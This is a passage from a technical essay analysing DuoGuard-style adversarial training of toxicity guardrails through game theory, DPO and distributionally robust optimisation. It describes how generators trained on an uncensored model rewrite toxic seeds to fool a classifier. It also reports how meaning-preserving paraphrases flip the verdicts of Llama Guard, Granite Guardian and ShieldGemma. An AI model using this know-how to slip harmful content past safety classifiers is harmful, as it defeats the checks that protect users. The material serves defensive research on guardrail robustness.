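The loss an adversary can force depends on how often it can make inputs with opposite labels identical. In *Lower Bounds on Cross-Entropy Loss in the Presence of Test-time Adversaries*, Bhagoji, Cullina and colleagues (2021) calculate the lowest log loss that any classifier can reach when an adversary may alter each input within set limits. They link two inputs with opposite labels if the adversary could turn both into the same input. The lowest loss is zero if there are no links. For two equally likely inputs that are linked, a classifier does best by giving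 each label a probability of one half, for a loss of 0.69. In the three-text game, any toxic seed and any benign seed can both become B, so without the KL penalty the generator could force a loss of at least 0.69 on any classifier.

Standard image datasets have almost no such collisions. Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, measured the distance between images with different labels as the largest difference in any pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1. In the training set of CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, the closest pair with different labels was 0.212 apart, while typical experiments let attackers change each pixel by at most 0.031. They proved that when classes are this far apart, some classifier labels every image correctly, even after any permitted alteration. Trained networks still make mistakes on altered images, which they attribute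 to the training methods, including poor generalisation to new images.

The contest between classifier and generator therefore needs ambiguous texts, wrong labels, limited data or a limited classifier. Toxicity classifiers face all of these.

### Ambiguity and wrong labels in DuoGuard's data

One of DuoGuard's seed sources is BeaverTails, a collection of questions to chatbots and the chatbots' answers. *CourtGuard* (2026) cites an 81.68% agreement rate among BeaverTails' human annotators on whether an exchange is safe. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (2026) examined BeaverTails items on which language-model annotators disagreed. Some answers declined to give the requested information but explained how to search for it. Others replied to hypothetical scenarios, or gave sexual information that people with different values would judge differently.

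BeaverTails includes labels from three workers for the same exchange. Deng and colleagues treated a prompt as unsafe if any of its labels was "unsafe", but kept only the answers whose labels were all "unsafe". A prompt with one "unsafe" label and two "safe" ones therefore has a training target of 1 instead of one third. *Distributions In, Distributions Out* (2025) argues against collapsing labels because, when annotators systematically disagree, the spread of their labels is a much better estimate of the posterior than any single vote. Still, a developer who would rather block too much than too little might deliberately choose the rule that one "unsafe" label is enough.

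The generator then puts ambiguity back in, because it is instructed to make both toxic and safe text "nuanced, subtle, and open to interpretation". Those instructions describe texts like B, which could come from either label.

Some labels are wrong, or at least contestable. *Paved with True Intents* (2026) reports that annotators relabelled prompts from WildGuardMix, another of DuoGuard's seed sources, and flipped the labels of 27.5% of them. The rate for the whole dataset is probably much lower, because the project picked prompts that a strong guardrail had misclassified. But a generator rewarded for the classifier's errors picks its texts in a similar way. The new labels are also contestable, since the annotators agreed with each other only moderately (a kappa of 0.55, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). Still, training on them raised the average F1 on held-out tests from 0.800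 to 0.811.

The ideal classifier offers no protection against wrong labels. For each text, it outputs the posterior probability of a toxic label, and wrong labels count toward that probability as much as right ones.

### What a trained network does instead

The derivation assumes access to t and b for every text. A real classifier learns from a sample in which most texts appear once, with one label. If B appears once and came from a toxic seed, the score that minimises the loss on the sample is 1. A classifier that could set each score independently would memorise the training texts in this way, and nothing would determine its scores for other texts. Goodfellow and colleagues warn that a discriminator trained to its optimum on a finite dataset would overfit.

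Gheibi and Ghazizadeh (2026), in *Same Target, Different Basins*, measured how much the loss rises when each image keeps one label, using CIFAR-10 images that many people had labelled. They proved that training on a label drawn at random from the votes has the same expected loss as training on the vote shares themselves. The equivalence held up well in practice when they drew a new label for each image on every pass through the data, with a log loss of 0.503 against people's votes. The loss rose to 0.669 when they kept each drawn label for 50 passes. A text from the generator also has one fixed label, although DuoGuard's training makes far fewer passes.

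A neural network can't set each score separately, which keeps it from pure memorisation. Changing its parameters to fix the score of one text also changes the scores of similar texts, so its score for B reflects the labels of texts that resemble B. This lets it classify texts it has never seen, but it also means the derivation no longer applies, because the derivation assumed that each score could be chosen independently.

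*When Does Optimizing a Proper Loss Yield Calibration?* (Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues, 2023) gives an example that closely resembles the three-text game. Points on a line between −3 and −1 always have label 0, points between 1 and 3 always have label 1, and points in between have either label with equal probability. Logistic regression, a simple classifier whose scores must follow a smooth S-shaped curve, can't reproduce a posterior that steps from 0 to one half to 1. The curve with the lowest log loss climbs from about 0.19 to 0.81 across the middle stretch, where every score should be one half. Minimising the right loss over too small a set of classifiers can therefore give the wrong probabilities, even with unlimited data.

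Large networks are flexible enough to avoid this failure. Błasiok and colleagues prove that a classifier is close to calibrated if no simple, smooth adjustment of its scores would reduce its loss by much. If a classifier is calibrated, its scores match how often texts are toxic, so about 40% of the texts it scores at 0.4 are toxic. They suggest that networks trained on very large datasets meet this condition because their loss is nearly the same on training data and new data.

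Guardrails built from language models fall short of the best response because their probabilities are poorly calibrated. In *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*, Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024) tested nine of them on twelve benchmarks and measured the average gap between their confidence and their accuracy. The lowest average gaps were 14.4 percentage points for prompts and 11.4 for chatbot answers, and anything above 10 usually counts as poor. Several of the models were more than 90% confident in most of their predictions. Even a guardrail that classified well could be badly calibrated. On prompts designed to get around a chatbot's safeguards, WildGuard had an F1 of 92.8% and a calibration gap of 34.9 points. Some of this miscalibration probably reflects differences between the benchmarks' definitions of harm and those the models were trained on, but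 overconfidence helps the generator whatever its cause.

Even training a classifier on the share of annotators who chose each label may not teach it which texts are ambiguous. In *What Majority Labels Hide* (2026), classifiers trained this way to detect sexism in Arabic were only slightly better than a simple word-frequency model at identifying comments that annotators disagreed about.

Trained classifiers also make mistakes on texts that aren't ambiguous at all. Pinneri and Louizos (2025), in *Guarding the Meaning*, give the example of a guardrail that scored the refusal "I am sorry, I cannot answer that" at 0.98 for safety and "I cannot engage in unsafe conversations" at 0.41. They had a language model paraphrase a set of texts, discarded paraphrases that it judged to have changed the meaning, and counted how often at least one of the remaining paraphrases reversed the guardrail's verdict:

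| Guardrail | Original rated confidently unsafe | Original rated uncertain | Original rated confidently safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 (8B) | 50.0% | 83.3% | 0.25% |
| Granite Guardian 3.1 (8B) | 60.0% | 23.6% | 0.06% |
| ShieldGemma (9B) | 38.9% | 50.0% | 0.58% |

The round percentages in the first column suggest that few texts fell into that group, and the small model that checked the paraphrases may have missed some changes of meaning. Still, ambiguity does not easily explain reversals from a confident "unsafe" label, and a generator that rewrites toxic seeds is well suited to finding them.

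Training can also correct many of these mistakes. Pinneri and Louizos trained the guardrails to give all paraphrases of a text similar scores, without new human labels. For the larger Granite Guardian, the reversal rate averaged over the three groups fell from 27.9% to 9.1%, and accuracy on BeaverTails rose from 80.8% to 82.9%. No amount of training could remove the loss on B, because its two labels conflict.

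## The generator's best response

When the classifier is fixed, the generator does best by reweighting the reference generator's probabilities toward texts the classifier gets wrong. Each text's weight is the classifier's probability of the correct label, raised to the power −1/β. When β is 1, a text whose correct label has a probability of 0.1 gets a weight of 10, while a text whose correct label has a probability of 1 gets a weight of 1.

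### Deriving the weights

For a given seed, let R(x̃) be the probability that the reference generator writes the text x̃, and let G(x̃) be the probability that the trained generator writes it. The reward r(x̃) is the classifier's log loss, −ln p(y | x̃). The generator's payoff on this seed is

Σ G(x̃) [ r(x̃) − β ln( G(x̃) / R(x̃) ) ].

Because r is β times the logarithm of exp(r/β), both terms fit inside one logarithm:

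−β Σ G(x̃) ln( G(x̃) / [ R(x̃) exp(r(x̃)/β) ] ).

The product in square brackets doesn't sum to 1 over all texts. Dividing it by its sum, Z, turns it into a distribution, G*, and the payoff becomes

β ln Z − β D(G‖G*).

*Reinforcement Learning* (2024) uses the same rewriting for language models with any reward. The generator can't affect Z, which depends only on the reference generator and the classifier. All it can do is reduce the KL divergence to zero by matching G*, so G* is its only best response. With log loss as the reward, exp(r/β) is the classifier's probability of the correct label to the power −1/β, which gives

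G*(x̃) = R(x̃) × p(y | x̃)^(−1/β) / Z.

A generator's payoff is lower than that of G* by β times its divergence from G*, so a generator close to G* does almost as well. When the classifier scored A, B and C at 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1, a generator that turned 30% of toxic seeds and 50% of benign ones into B had a payoff of 0.316. The best response would have turned 31% and 55% into B, for a payoff of 0.318.

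### The best response in the three-text game

Against the classifier's own best response, which scores B at 1/3, the calculation with β at 1 is:

| Seed | Text | Reference probability | Classifier's probability of the correct label | Reference probability × weight | Best response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic | A | 0.8 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.57 |
| Toxic | B | 0.2 | 1/3 | 0.6 | 0.43 |
| Benign | C | 0.6 | 1 | 0.6 | 0.50 |
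| Benign | B | 0.4 | 2/3 | 0.6 | 0.50 |

The share of B more than doubles for toxic seeds but rises only from 0.4 to 0.5 for benign ones. The classifier leans towards labelling B benign, so its error on B is larger when the seed is toxic. Overall, B rises from 30% of the generated texts to 46%.

The classifier's average log loss rises from 0.19 to 0.34. The generator incurs a KL penalty of 0.08 for this, so its payoff is 0.26. It still writes A and C about half the time, even though they earn no reward, because dropping them entirely would raise the penalty by more than it raised the log loss.

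The weights don't depend on whether the classifier labels a text correctly. At a threshold of 0.5, a toxic text with a score of 0.6 is classified correctly, but with β = 1 it still gets a weight of 1.67. The best response therefore includes many texts that the classifier labels correctly but without much confidence.

### What β does to the classifier's task

Suppose the developers fix the classifier's scores first and the generator then plays its best response. The KL divergence from G* is zero, so the payoff on each seed is β ln Z. Averaged over the seeds, it is

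average of β ln [ Σ R(x̃) × p(y | x̃)^(−1/β) ].

The trained generator no longer appears in this expression. The classifier therefore minimises a loss on the reference generator's texts that counts bad mistakes more heavily than log loss does. In the three-text game, raising the score of B from 1/3 to 0.4 increases the log loss on reference texts from 0.191 to 0.194, but lowers the payoff after the generator's response from 0.259 to 0.249, because the generator gains less by turning toxic seeds into B.

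DuoGuard trains its classifier with log loss on texts from the latest generator, rather than minimising this expression directly. When the generator is at its best response, the gradient of the log loss on its texts equals the gradient of this expression, so a small enough training step on those texts reduces both.

The value of β determines how far the generator can depart from the reference. The following table keeps the score of B at 1/3:

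| β | Toxic seed becomes B | Benign seed becomes B | Payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very large | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.19 |
| 10 | 0.22 | 0.41 | 0.20 |
| 1 | 0.43 | 0.50 | 0.26 |
| 0.1 | nearly 1 | 0.97 | 0.63 |
| Close to 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.75 |

When β is very large, the generator stays at the reference, and the classifier trains on reference texts as usual. When β is large but finite, the payoff is approximately the average log loss plus 1/(2β) times the variance of the loss among the rewrites of each seed. The adversary therefore first penalises a classifier that does well on most rewrites of a seed and badly on a few.

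As β approaches zero, only the worst rewrite of each seed matters, however rarely the reference generator would write it. In the three-text game, the generator then always writes B, and the classifier does best by scoring B at one half, which gives the loss of 0.69 that follows from Bhagoji and colleagues' analysis.

Small changes in β can have large effects on rare texts. In the earlier example, the reference generator writes nonsense one time in a thousand, and the best response at β = 1 writes it 8% of the time. Halving β squares every weight, so nonsense gets a weight of 10,000 instead of 100, and the best response writes it 89% of the time. DuoGuard sets β to 0.01 in its experiments, which would raise the weights at β = 1 to the hundredth power.

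### Texts the reference generator never writes

If a text has a reference probability of zero, its probability in the best response is also zero, whatever weight the classifier's error gives it.

A language model rarely gives a text a probability of exactly zero, because it normally gives every possible next token some small chance. But the formula assumes that the reward of every text is available to the generator, and in practice training only uses the rewards of sampled texts. A misspelled slur with a probability of one in a trillion will almost certainly not appear in a few million samples. The range of attacks the classifier is trained against therefore depends heavily on the reference generator, and adjusting β can't make up for a poor one.

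The best response can only choose among texts the reference generator can produce, which is especially limiting for toxic seeds. Most chatbots are trained to refuse to write abuse, so using one as the reference generator would mostly produce refusals. Deng and colleagues avoided this by starting from dolphin-2.9.4-llama3.1-8b, an uncensored multilingual model with eight billion parameters. They still depend on the model's skill in each language. If its German insults are stilted, the best response's German insults will be too.

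### How DPO reaches the best response

The formula gives the right probabilities but not a way to train a language model to produce them. Calculating Z would require summing the weights of every possible text. Deng and colleagues instead train the generator with direct preference optimization (DPO), which learns from pairs of outputs with one marked as preferred. They chose DPO over PPO, a reinforcement learning method that has the model write new texts throughout training, because they considered it more stable and less compute-intensive.

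Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, designed the method for training chatbots on human judgements. They assumed the Bradley–Terry model of paired comparisons, which dates from 1952. It gives each output a score and makes the chance of preferring one output to another depend on the difference between their scores:

probability of preferring output 1 to output 2 = exp(r₁) / ( exp(r₁) + exp(r₂) ).

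Deng and colleagues use the classifier's log loss as the score. If the classifier gives the correct label probability p₁ on the first text and p₂ on the second, the chance of preferring the first simplifies to p₂ / (p₁ + p₂). For a toxic seed in the three-text game, p is 1 for A and 1/3 for B, so the chance of preferring B is 75%. For a benign seed, the chance of preferring B to C is 60%.

The next step is to solve the best-response formula for the reward, which gives

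r(x̃) = β ln( G*(x̃) / R(x̃) ) + β ln Z.

The last term is the same for every rewrite of a seed, so it cancels when one rewrite's reward is subtracted from another's, and the sum that nobody could compute is no longer needed. DPO replaces G* with the generator being trained and uses the resulting rewards to predict which text in each pair wins. It trains the generator by minimising the log loss of those predictions, which makes this a classification problem as well.

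In the three-text game, DPO gives the same answer as the formula. B beats A with odds of 3 to 1, so with β = 1, DPO's loss is lowest when the ratio of B to A is three times its value under the reference generator. The ratio therefore rises from 0.25 (0.2/0.8) to 0.75, which makes B 43% of the rewrites. For benign seeds the odds are 3 to 2, so the ratio of B to C rises from 0.67 to 1.

A preferred text doesn't have to become the more common one. B is preferred to A three times out of four, but the best response still writes A more often because the reference generator strongly favours it. Wills, Li and colleagues (2026) make this point in general in *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization*. DPO's loss measures how a pair's relative probability has changed from the reference, and doesn't directly measure which of the two is now more likely.

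DPO is a roundabout choice here, since it was meant for cases where the reward is unknown and has to be inferred from people's preferences. Deng and colleagues can calculate a classifier's log loss for any text. *Reinforcement Learning* gives DPO's restriction to preference data as its main drawback, because other methods can use a known reward directly.

Still, an experiment by Rafailov and colleagues suggests that little may be lost. They trained GPT-2-large to continue film reviews positively, using a sentiment classifier both to choose the winner of each pair and to measure the reward. At every level of KL divergence from the reference model, DPO achieved higher reward than PPO, even when PPO used the classifier's scores directly. This setup is close to the generator's situation, except that the classifier stayed fixed and the task was much easier than writing subtle abuse in four languages.

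### When DPO misses the best response

Deng and colleagues use a proposition from Azar and colleagues (2024) to prove that DPO has the right optimum. Under that proposition, if some reward function minimises the Bradley–Terry loss on the preference data, DPO has the same optimum as maximising that reward with a KL penalty, even if the Bradley–Terry model doesn't describe the preferences perfectly. Such a reward exists in Deng and colleagues' theory because they generate the preferences from the log loss. They show that it is the log loss plus an arbitrary constant for each seed, which doesn't affect the best response.

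The condition fails if one text always wins. No finite difference in reward makes the Bradley–Terry probability equal to 1, so the loss keeps falling as the difference grows, and no reward function minimises it. In the three-text game, if B beat A every time, DPO would keep moving probability from A to B until A had none left, whatever β was. *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) attributes this criticism to Azar and colleagues, who argued that DPO overfits and ignores the KL penalty when preferences are deterministic or nearly so. This matters for DuoGuard because its actual pairs record yes-or-no preferences.

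*Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024) describes IPO, a replacement that Azar and colleagues proposed. IPO gives the winning text a fixed advantage and penalises the model for going above or below it. If B always beat A in the three-text game and β were 1, IPO would stop with B at 29% of the rewrites of a toxic seed. This is below the best response of 43%, but the KL penalty still constrains the generator.

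Preferences can also be too inconsistent for any set of scores to fit. Wills and colleagues show that scores fit if and only if the log odds of the preferences add up to zero around every loop of three outputs. Suppose one rewrite beats a second 90% of the time, and the second beats a third 90% of the time. For scores to fit, the first must beat the third 98.8% of the time. If it does so only 90% of the time, no scores fit, even though the three rewrites have a clear order. They also prove that a larger network can't remove this error. Preferences calculated from the classifier's log loss always meet the condition, because each text has a single score.

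The pairs also have to cover the texts that matter, because DPO constrains the ratio between the probabilities of the two texts in a pair but not their sum. Suppose a reference generator writes one text with probability 0.5, a second with 0.1 and other texts with 0.4, and the training pairs compare only the first two. If the target is to triple the second text's probability relative to the first, probabilities of 0.1 for the first and 0.06 for the second minimize the DPO loss. The preferred text's probability has then fallen from 0.1 to 0.06, while the total for the other texts has risen from 0.4 to 0.84.

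*Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (2024) reports that several groups have seen DPO lower the probability of both texts in a preference pair. The paper gives an example in which DPO wrongly extrapolates high rewards to outputs missing from the data. It concludes that DPO needs a large β to avoid overfitting, but that a large β keeps the model too close to the reference model. It proposes a different penalty, based on chi-squared divergence, that works with a smaller β.

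The adversarial game would partly correct such a failure. If the generator drifted towards texts that nobody had compared, Deng and colleagues would sample those texts in the next round and the classifier would score them. But for one round, the generator would have produced texts that were not especially hard to classify.

### An earlier game with a language model as adversary

Four years before DuoGuard, *Modeling the Second Player in Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Michel, Hashimoto and Neubig, 2021) trained toxicity classifiers against a language model whose best response has the same form. Its concern was neglected groups of users rather than attackers. Ordinary training minimises the average loss, so a classifier can do well on average but badly on a group that contributes little of the data. In toxicity datasets, features of minority dialects tend to occur alongside toxic labels,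 and classifiers trained on the data exaggerate the association.

Distributionally robust optimization (DRO) minimizes the loss on the worst of a set of possible data distributions, instead of the average loss. If the set is too small, it leaves out the neglected groups, and if it is too large, it includes distributions on which no classifier could do well. Michel and colleagues used a language model to search for the worst distribution, and limited that distribution's KL divergence from the real data. They called the method parametric DRO (P-DRO).

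They couldn't enforce the limit exactly on a neural network, so they replaced it with a penalty whose weight, τ, has the same role as β. Under a simplifying assumption about the ratio of two densities, the adversary's best response is the real data distribution multiplied by exp(loss/τ) and normalised. With log loss, this is the generator's formula with the real data distribution in place of the reference generator's. The adversary also has the same limitation as the generator, since it can't produce examples that have zero probability under the distribution it reweights.

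Unlike DuoGuard's generator, which rewrites whatever seeds it receives, the P-DRO adversary chooses texts and labels together, so it can change the mix of toxic and benign examples. If the reference texts in the three-text game were real data and τ were 1, this adversary would respond to a score of 1/3 on B by raising the share of toxic examples from 50% to 54%.

### Reweighting real texts

Michel and colleagues trained the classifier only on real texts, because they worried that a poor adversary would generate invalid examples and that the classifier would learn from them. They weighted each text by the ratio of its current probability under the adversary to its probability at the start of training, so a tweet whose probability had tripled counted three times as much.

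Each tweet keeps its original label, so this method has no label drift, but the classifier never sees new text. Michel (2021) describes the approach in his thesis, *Learning Neural Models for Natural Language Processing*, as using the diversity already present in the training data. The method can give more weight to a few hundred tweets in a rare dialect, but it can't add French insults to an English dataset, and supplying that kind of missing data is DuoGuard's main purpose.

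Reweighting also reduces the need for a generator that writes well. In one experiment, Michel and colleagues replaced the adversary with a language model that was much worse at predicting text, with more than four times the perplexity. The classifier still became more robust than it did with ordinary training.

The adversary was hard to train stably. The derivation calls for minimising D(G‖G*), which requires sampling from the adversary and produces very noisy gradients. Michel and colleagues instead minimised D(G*‖G), which they called "a rather crude approximation". This substitution turns the adversary's task into ordinary language modelling on real examples, with more weight on those the classifier gets wrong.

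They tested these choices on an artificial problem with 10,000 points from two groups, one of them 50 times as large as the other. A simple linear classifier had to separate two classes, but the right boundary was different in each group. The adversary could only move the centre of a bell-shaped distribution over the points. The table gives percentages with standard deviations over ten runs:

| Training | Average accuracy | Accuracy on the worse group |
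|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 84.7 ± 0.1 | 49.8 ± 0.1 |
| Adversary with no KL limit | 50.0 ± 0.1 | 49.9 ± 0.1 |
| Adversary with a KL limit | 76.6 ± 9.9 | 58.4 ± 9.3 |
| KL penalty and reversed divergence | 77.0 ± 0.4 | 64.3 ± 1.3 |

Without a limit, training diverged every time and the classifier ended up guessing. The limit prevented this, but results varied widely from run to run until the researchers also changed the adversary's objective. The experiment supports some kind of KL restraint, though the problem is far simpler than text. It also shows that a restraint alone isn't enough to stabilize training.

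### Results on toxic tweets

Michel and colleagues then used two collections of tweets. DWMW17 has about 25,000 tweets, labelled as hate speech, offensive or neither. FDCL18 has about 100,000, labelled as hateful, abusive, normal or spam. An automatic classifier assigned each tweet to one of four varieties of English (White-aligned, African American, Hispanic or other). Each combination of variety and label formed a group, and the researchers merged groups with fewer than 100 test tweets.

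The table gives accuracy in percent, with standard deviations over five runs. "Worst" is the accuracy on the group where the classifier did worst. Exact reweighting applies the best-response formula directly to each batch of training texts, without a language model. Topic reweighting adjusts the weights of automatically detected topics. The last row is a reference point because only that method uses the group labels in training.

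| Training | DWMW17 worst | DWMW17 average | FDCL18 worst | FDCL18 average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 53.2 ± 1.7 | 69.4 ± 0.5 | 19.6 ± 7.0 | 81.6 ± 0.3 |
| Topic reweighting | 45.3 ± 3.5 | 61.7 ± 5.0 | 16.5 ± 5.5 | 80.5 ± 0.5 |
| Exact reweighting | 54.1 ± 1.1 | 70.5 ± 0.6 | 17.5 ± 6.4 | 81.2 ± 0.1 |
| P-DRO | 69.1 ± 1.7 | 69.7 ± 2.5 | 30.3 ± 10.1 | 79.9 ± 1.4 |
| Known groups | 74.5 ± 1.7 | 65.8 ± 0.8 | 55.2 ± 4.0 | 72.4 ± 2.6 |

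The result on DWMW17 is strong because the worst group gained 16 points, many times the variation between runs, and the average didn't fall. On FDCL18 the worst group gained 11 points, but the five runs varied too much to establish the size of the gain, and the classifier was still wrong on more than two thirds of that group.

Part of the benefit comes from knowing when to stop training. The usual rule of stopping when the average result on held-out data is best favours classifiers that neglect small groups. Michel and colleagues instead saved adversaries from different stages of training and kept the classifier that did best against the toughest of them. They excluded any adversary whose KL divergence exceeded ln 10, a limit that roughly prevents an adversary from concentrating on less than a tenth of the data.

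In a second comparison, every method could use the group labels of the held-out data for stopping and for choosing settings. Ordinary training reached 34.1% accuracy on the worst group of FDCL18, higher than P-DRO without the labels. P-DRO rose to 47.6% with them, so the adversary still helped, though average accuracy fell by about four points. On DWMW17, however, P-DRO's worst-group accuracy was 63.1% with the labels and 69.1% without them. More information shouldn't make a method worse, so the figures probably depend on the choice of settings more than the standard deviations suggest.

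### The successor, and the trouble with an exact best response

A year later, *Distributionally Robust Models with Parametric Likelihood Ratios* (Michel, Hashimoto and Neubig, 2022) replaced the language model with a second classifier-like network that reads a text and its label and outputs a weight. The new method, RP-DRO, rescales the weights within each batch and keeps the KL penalty. On FDCL18 the worst group reached 53.5%, with a standard deviation of 1.7 points, compared with 30.3% for P-DRO. This is nearly as good as training with known groups, although the average fell to 76.6%. RP-DRO also works on images, where P-DRO's generative models had proved too slow. These results suggest that an adversary that only reweights existing texts has little need to generate text.

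The poor results of exact reweighting are more surprising. It computes the best response within each batch, which P-DRO only approximates, yet P-DRO did far better on both collections. Michel and colleagues suggest that this is because the exact weights depend only on the loss, so wrongly labelled texts, which have a high loss, get high weights. A network is less able to single out individual errors and tends to pick up patterns, such as a dialect the classifier handles badly.

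They checked this on film reviews by replacing 10% of the training labels with random ones. Average accuracy fell by about 20 points with exact reweighting but by about 5 with RP-DRO. In another artificial test, they brought the adversary closer to its best response by letting it take several training steps for each step of the classifier. The classifier's accuracy on the worse group fell, and it fell further when the adversary was a larger network.

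These experiments used real texts, so their results don't apply directly to a generator. But a wrong label has the same effect in the generator's formula, which gives very large weights to harmless rewrites of a seed that annotators wrongly marked as toxic. Deng and colleagues' theory assumes that the generator reaches its best response in every round. When seed labels are as unreliable as some of DuoGuard's, a generator that doesn't fully reach its best response may train a better classifier.

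## When an equilibrium exists, and what it guarantees

The game between classifier and generator has an equilibrium if both players can set their probabilities freely, apart from a few limits that Deng and colleagues list in their appendix. At that equilibrium, the classifier's average log loss has an upper bound against every generator, including those it wasn't trained against. Neural networks can't set each probability freely, so the theorem doesn't cover the models that developers train, although a version of the bound still holds for them.

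### The conditions

Deng and colleagues let each player choose any probabilities, subject to four conditions, in which γ, α and δ are all positive numbers:

- The number of possible texts is finite.
- The classifier never gives either label a probability below a floor, γ.
- The generator writes every text with a probability of at least α, averaged over the seeds.
- The sum Z, which turns the generator's weights into probabilities, is at least δ.

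The first condition makes each strategy a finite list of numbers. The condition is harmless because language models have a maximum text length, but the list is very long. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10^100 texts of exactly 20 tokens.

The floor keeps the log loss finite. With γ at 0.01, for example, the loss on a text can't exceed 4.61.

The third condition keeps the classifier's best response well defined, because that response divides by the probability of the text. If there are 10^100 texts, α can't exceed 10^−100, since the probabilities add up to one. The size of α doesn't affect whether an equilibrium exists, but it matters in the proof that the updates converge.

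The condition on Z is redundant. Each weight is a probability raised to a negative power, so it is at least 1, and so is Z.

The generator's strategy space must also exclude texts that the reference generator has zero probability of producing from the same seed, because they would make the KL penalty infinite.

The floor conflicts with the best response that Deng and colleagues derive for the classifier. In the three-text game, A comes only from toxic seeds, so the posterior probability that it is benign is zero, which is below any floor. Clipping the posterior to the nearest allowed score fixes this. With a floor of 0.01, A gets 0.99 and C gets 0.01, and the loss on each is 0.01 instead of zero. The convergence proof still holds because clipping never moves two scores further apart.

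### Von Neumann's theorem

Von Neumann's result for matching pennies covered games with finitely many actions. Deng and colleagues use a version for continuous strategies. It has two requirements:

- Both strategy spaces are convex and compact. A space is convex if the average of any two strategies is also a strategy. Compactness means that it is bounded and includes its own edges, so that a best choice exists.
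- The payoff is continuous, convex in the strategy of the player who minimises it, and concave in the strategy of the player who maximises it.

The minimising player then gets the same payoff whether she commits first or second.

The payoff is convex in the classifier's probabilities because averaging two classifiers' probabilities never gives a loss higher than the average of their losses. Suppose one classifier gives the correct label a probability of 0.2 and another gives it 0.8. Their losses are 1.61 and 0.22, which average 0.92. A classifier that uses the average probability, 0.5, has a loss of 0.69.

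The generator's payoff is concave in its distribution. The average of two distributions has a log loss equal to the average of their log losses and a KL penalty no greater than the average of their penalties, so its payoff is at least the average of their payoffs.

The theorem implies that an equilibrium exists, with the common payoff v as the value of the game. Some classifier keeps the payoff at or below v against every generator, and some generator keeps it at or above v against every classifier. When these two play each other, the payoff is exactly v, and neither can do better by changing its strategy alone. This pair is unique for any positive β, because the payoff is strictly convex in the classifier's strategy and strictly concave in the generator's wherever texts have positive probability.

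The classifier doesn't need to randomize, unlike the players in matching pennies, because averaging the scores of two classifiers is at least as good as picking one of them at random. The generator's strategy is already a probability distribution.

### The equilibrium of the three-text game

Let c be the classifier's score for B, with β at 1 and the floor small enough to ignore. The generator's best response turns a toxic seed into B with probability 0.2/(0.2 + 0.8c) and a benign seed into B with probability 0.4/(1 − 0.6c). The classifier's best response sets c to the toxic share of the resulting Bs. Both hold at once when

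c² + 2c − 1 = 0,

which gives c = √2 − 1, or about 0.41.

At this score the generator turns 38% of toxic seeds and 53% of benign seeds into B. The average log loss is 0.31 and the KL penalty is 0.06, so the value of the game is 0.25.

Deng and colleagues describe the equilibrium as a state in which the guardrail detects all possible harmful inputs as well as it can, but its performance may still be poor. With β at 0.01, as in DuoGuard's experiments, the equilibrium generator produces almost nothing but B, and the value rises to 0.68. The classifier can do no better than guess on nearly every text it receives.

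### The bound on log loss

At equilibrium, no generator can get a payoff above v against the equilibrium classifier. The payoff is the average log loss minus the penalty, so for every generator

average log loss ≤ v + β × D(generator ‖ reference generator).

Suppose the value is 0.2, β is 0.01 and an attacker's distribution has a KL divergence of 50 from the reference. The bound is then 0.2 + 0.01 × 50 = 0.7, which is about the loss of a classifier that gives every label a probability of one half.

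A generator can plausibly reach a divergence of 50. It does so if it always answers a seed with one particular 20-token text and the reference generator gives each of those tokens a probability of about 8%. At the same probability per token, a 100-token text has a divergence of 250, and the bound of 2.7 allows the classifier's average probability for the correct label to be as low as about 7%.

The value itself depends on β, so lowering β doesn't simply tighten the bound. In the three-text game, the equilibrium classifiers for two settings of β have these bounds and actual losses:

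| Generator | Bound, β = 1 | Actual loss, β = 1 | Bound, β = 0.01 | Actual loss, β = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.68 | 0.21 |
| Always writes B | 1.51 | 0.71 | 0.69 | 0.69 |

A small β makes the bound tight against generators far from the reference but loose against those near it. The two classifiers' actual losses differ little in this game, so most of the change is in the guaranteed bound.

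A bound on average log loss also gives a weak bound on the error rate. At a threshold of 0.5, each wrong decision adds at least 0.69 to the total loss, so the error rate can't exceed the average log loss divided by 0.69. An average log loss of 0.2 allows an error rate of up to 29%, and one of 0.7 allows any error rate.

People who evade a toxicity classifier send only toxic texts, whereas v is an average over toxic and non-toxic seeds. The generator can always stay at the reference and incur no penalty, so no seed contributes a negative amount to v. If half the seeds are toxic, the value for toxic seeds alone is therefore at most 2v. In the example above, the bound against an attacker would start from as much as 0.4 instead of 0.2.

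The bound gives no guarantee for a text that the reference generator cannot write, because the KL divergence is infinite. For rare texts, it is surprisingly strong in theory. A misspelled slur with a reference probability of one in a trillion adds only 0.28 to the bound when β is 0.01. But the bound applies to a classifier that has played against every possible distribution, whereas a real one learns only from sampled texts.

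The bound also applies to texts whose original labels are no longer correct, so it limits how confidently the classifier can label a harmless rewrite of an insult as benign.

### Deterministic players

A similar game has no equilibrium when neither player can randomize. Pinot, Ettedgui and colleagues (2020), in *Randomization matters. How to defend against strong adversarial attacks*, studied a classifier that assigns each point one of two labels and an adversary that may move each point a short distance. The payoff is the error rate minus a small penalty for moving points.

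The adversary's best response is to attack only the points near the boundary, since moving any others would incur a penalty and achieve nothing. Under the simpler of the two penalties that Pinot and colleagues consider, which applies to each point moved, the adversary pushes those points across. The strip they leave no longer contains points of its original class, so any point now found there probably belongs to the other class. The classifier does best by switching the label it assigns in that strip, and then the old attack no longer works. Pinot and colleagues prove that no pair of choices is an equilibrium under either penalty, because one player can always do better by changing its choice.

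Removing the penalty can restore an equilibrium, but a useless one. An adversary with no penalty for pointless moves may push every point towards the boundary, leaving the classifier no better boundary to choose. *Nash Equilibria and Pitfalls of Adversarial Training in Adversarial Robustness Games* (Balcan, Pukdee and colleagues, 2023) found a more useful equilibrium in a game between a linear classifier and an adversary that attacks even when the attack doesn't change the verdict. At that equilibrium, the classifier ignores every feature that the adversary is strong enough to reverse. The game has this equilibrium without being convex-concave, so the conditions of von Neumann's theorem are sufficient for an equilibrium but not necessary.

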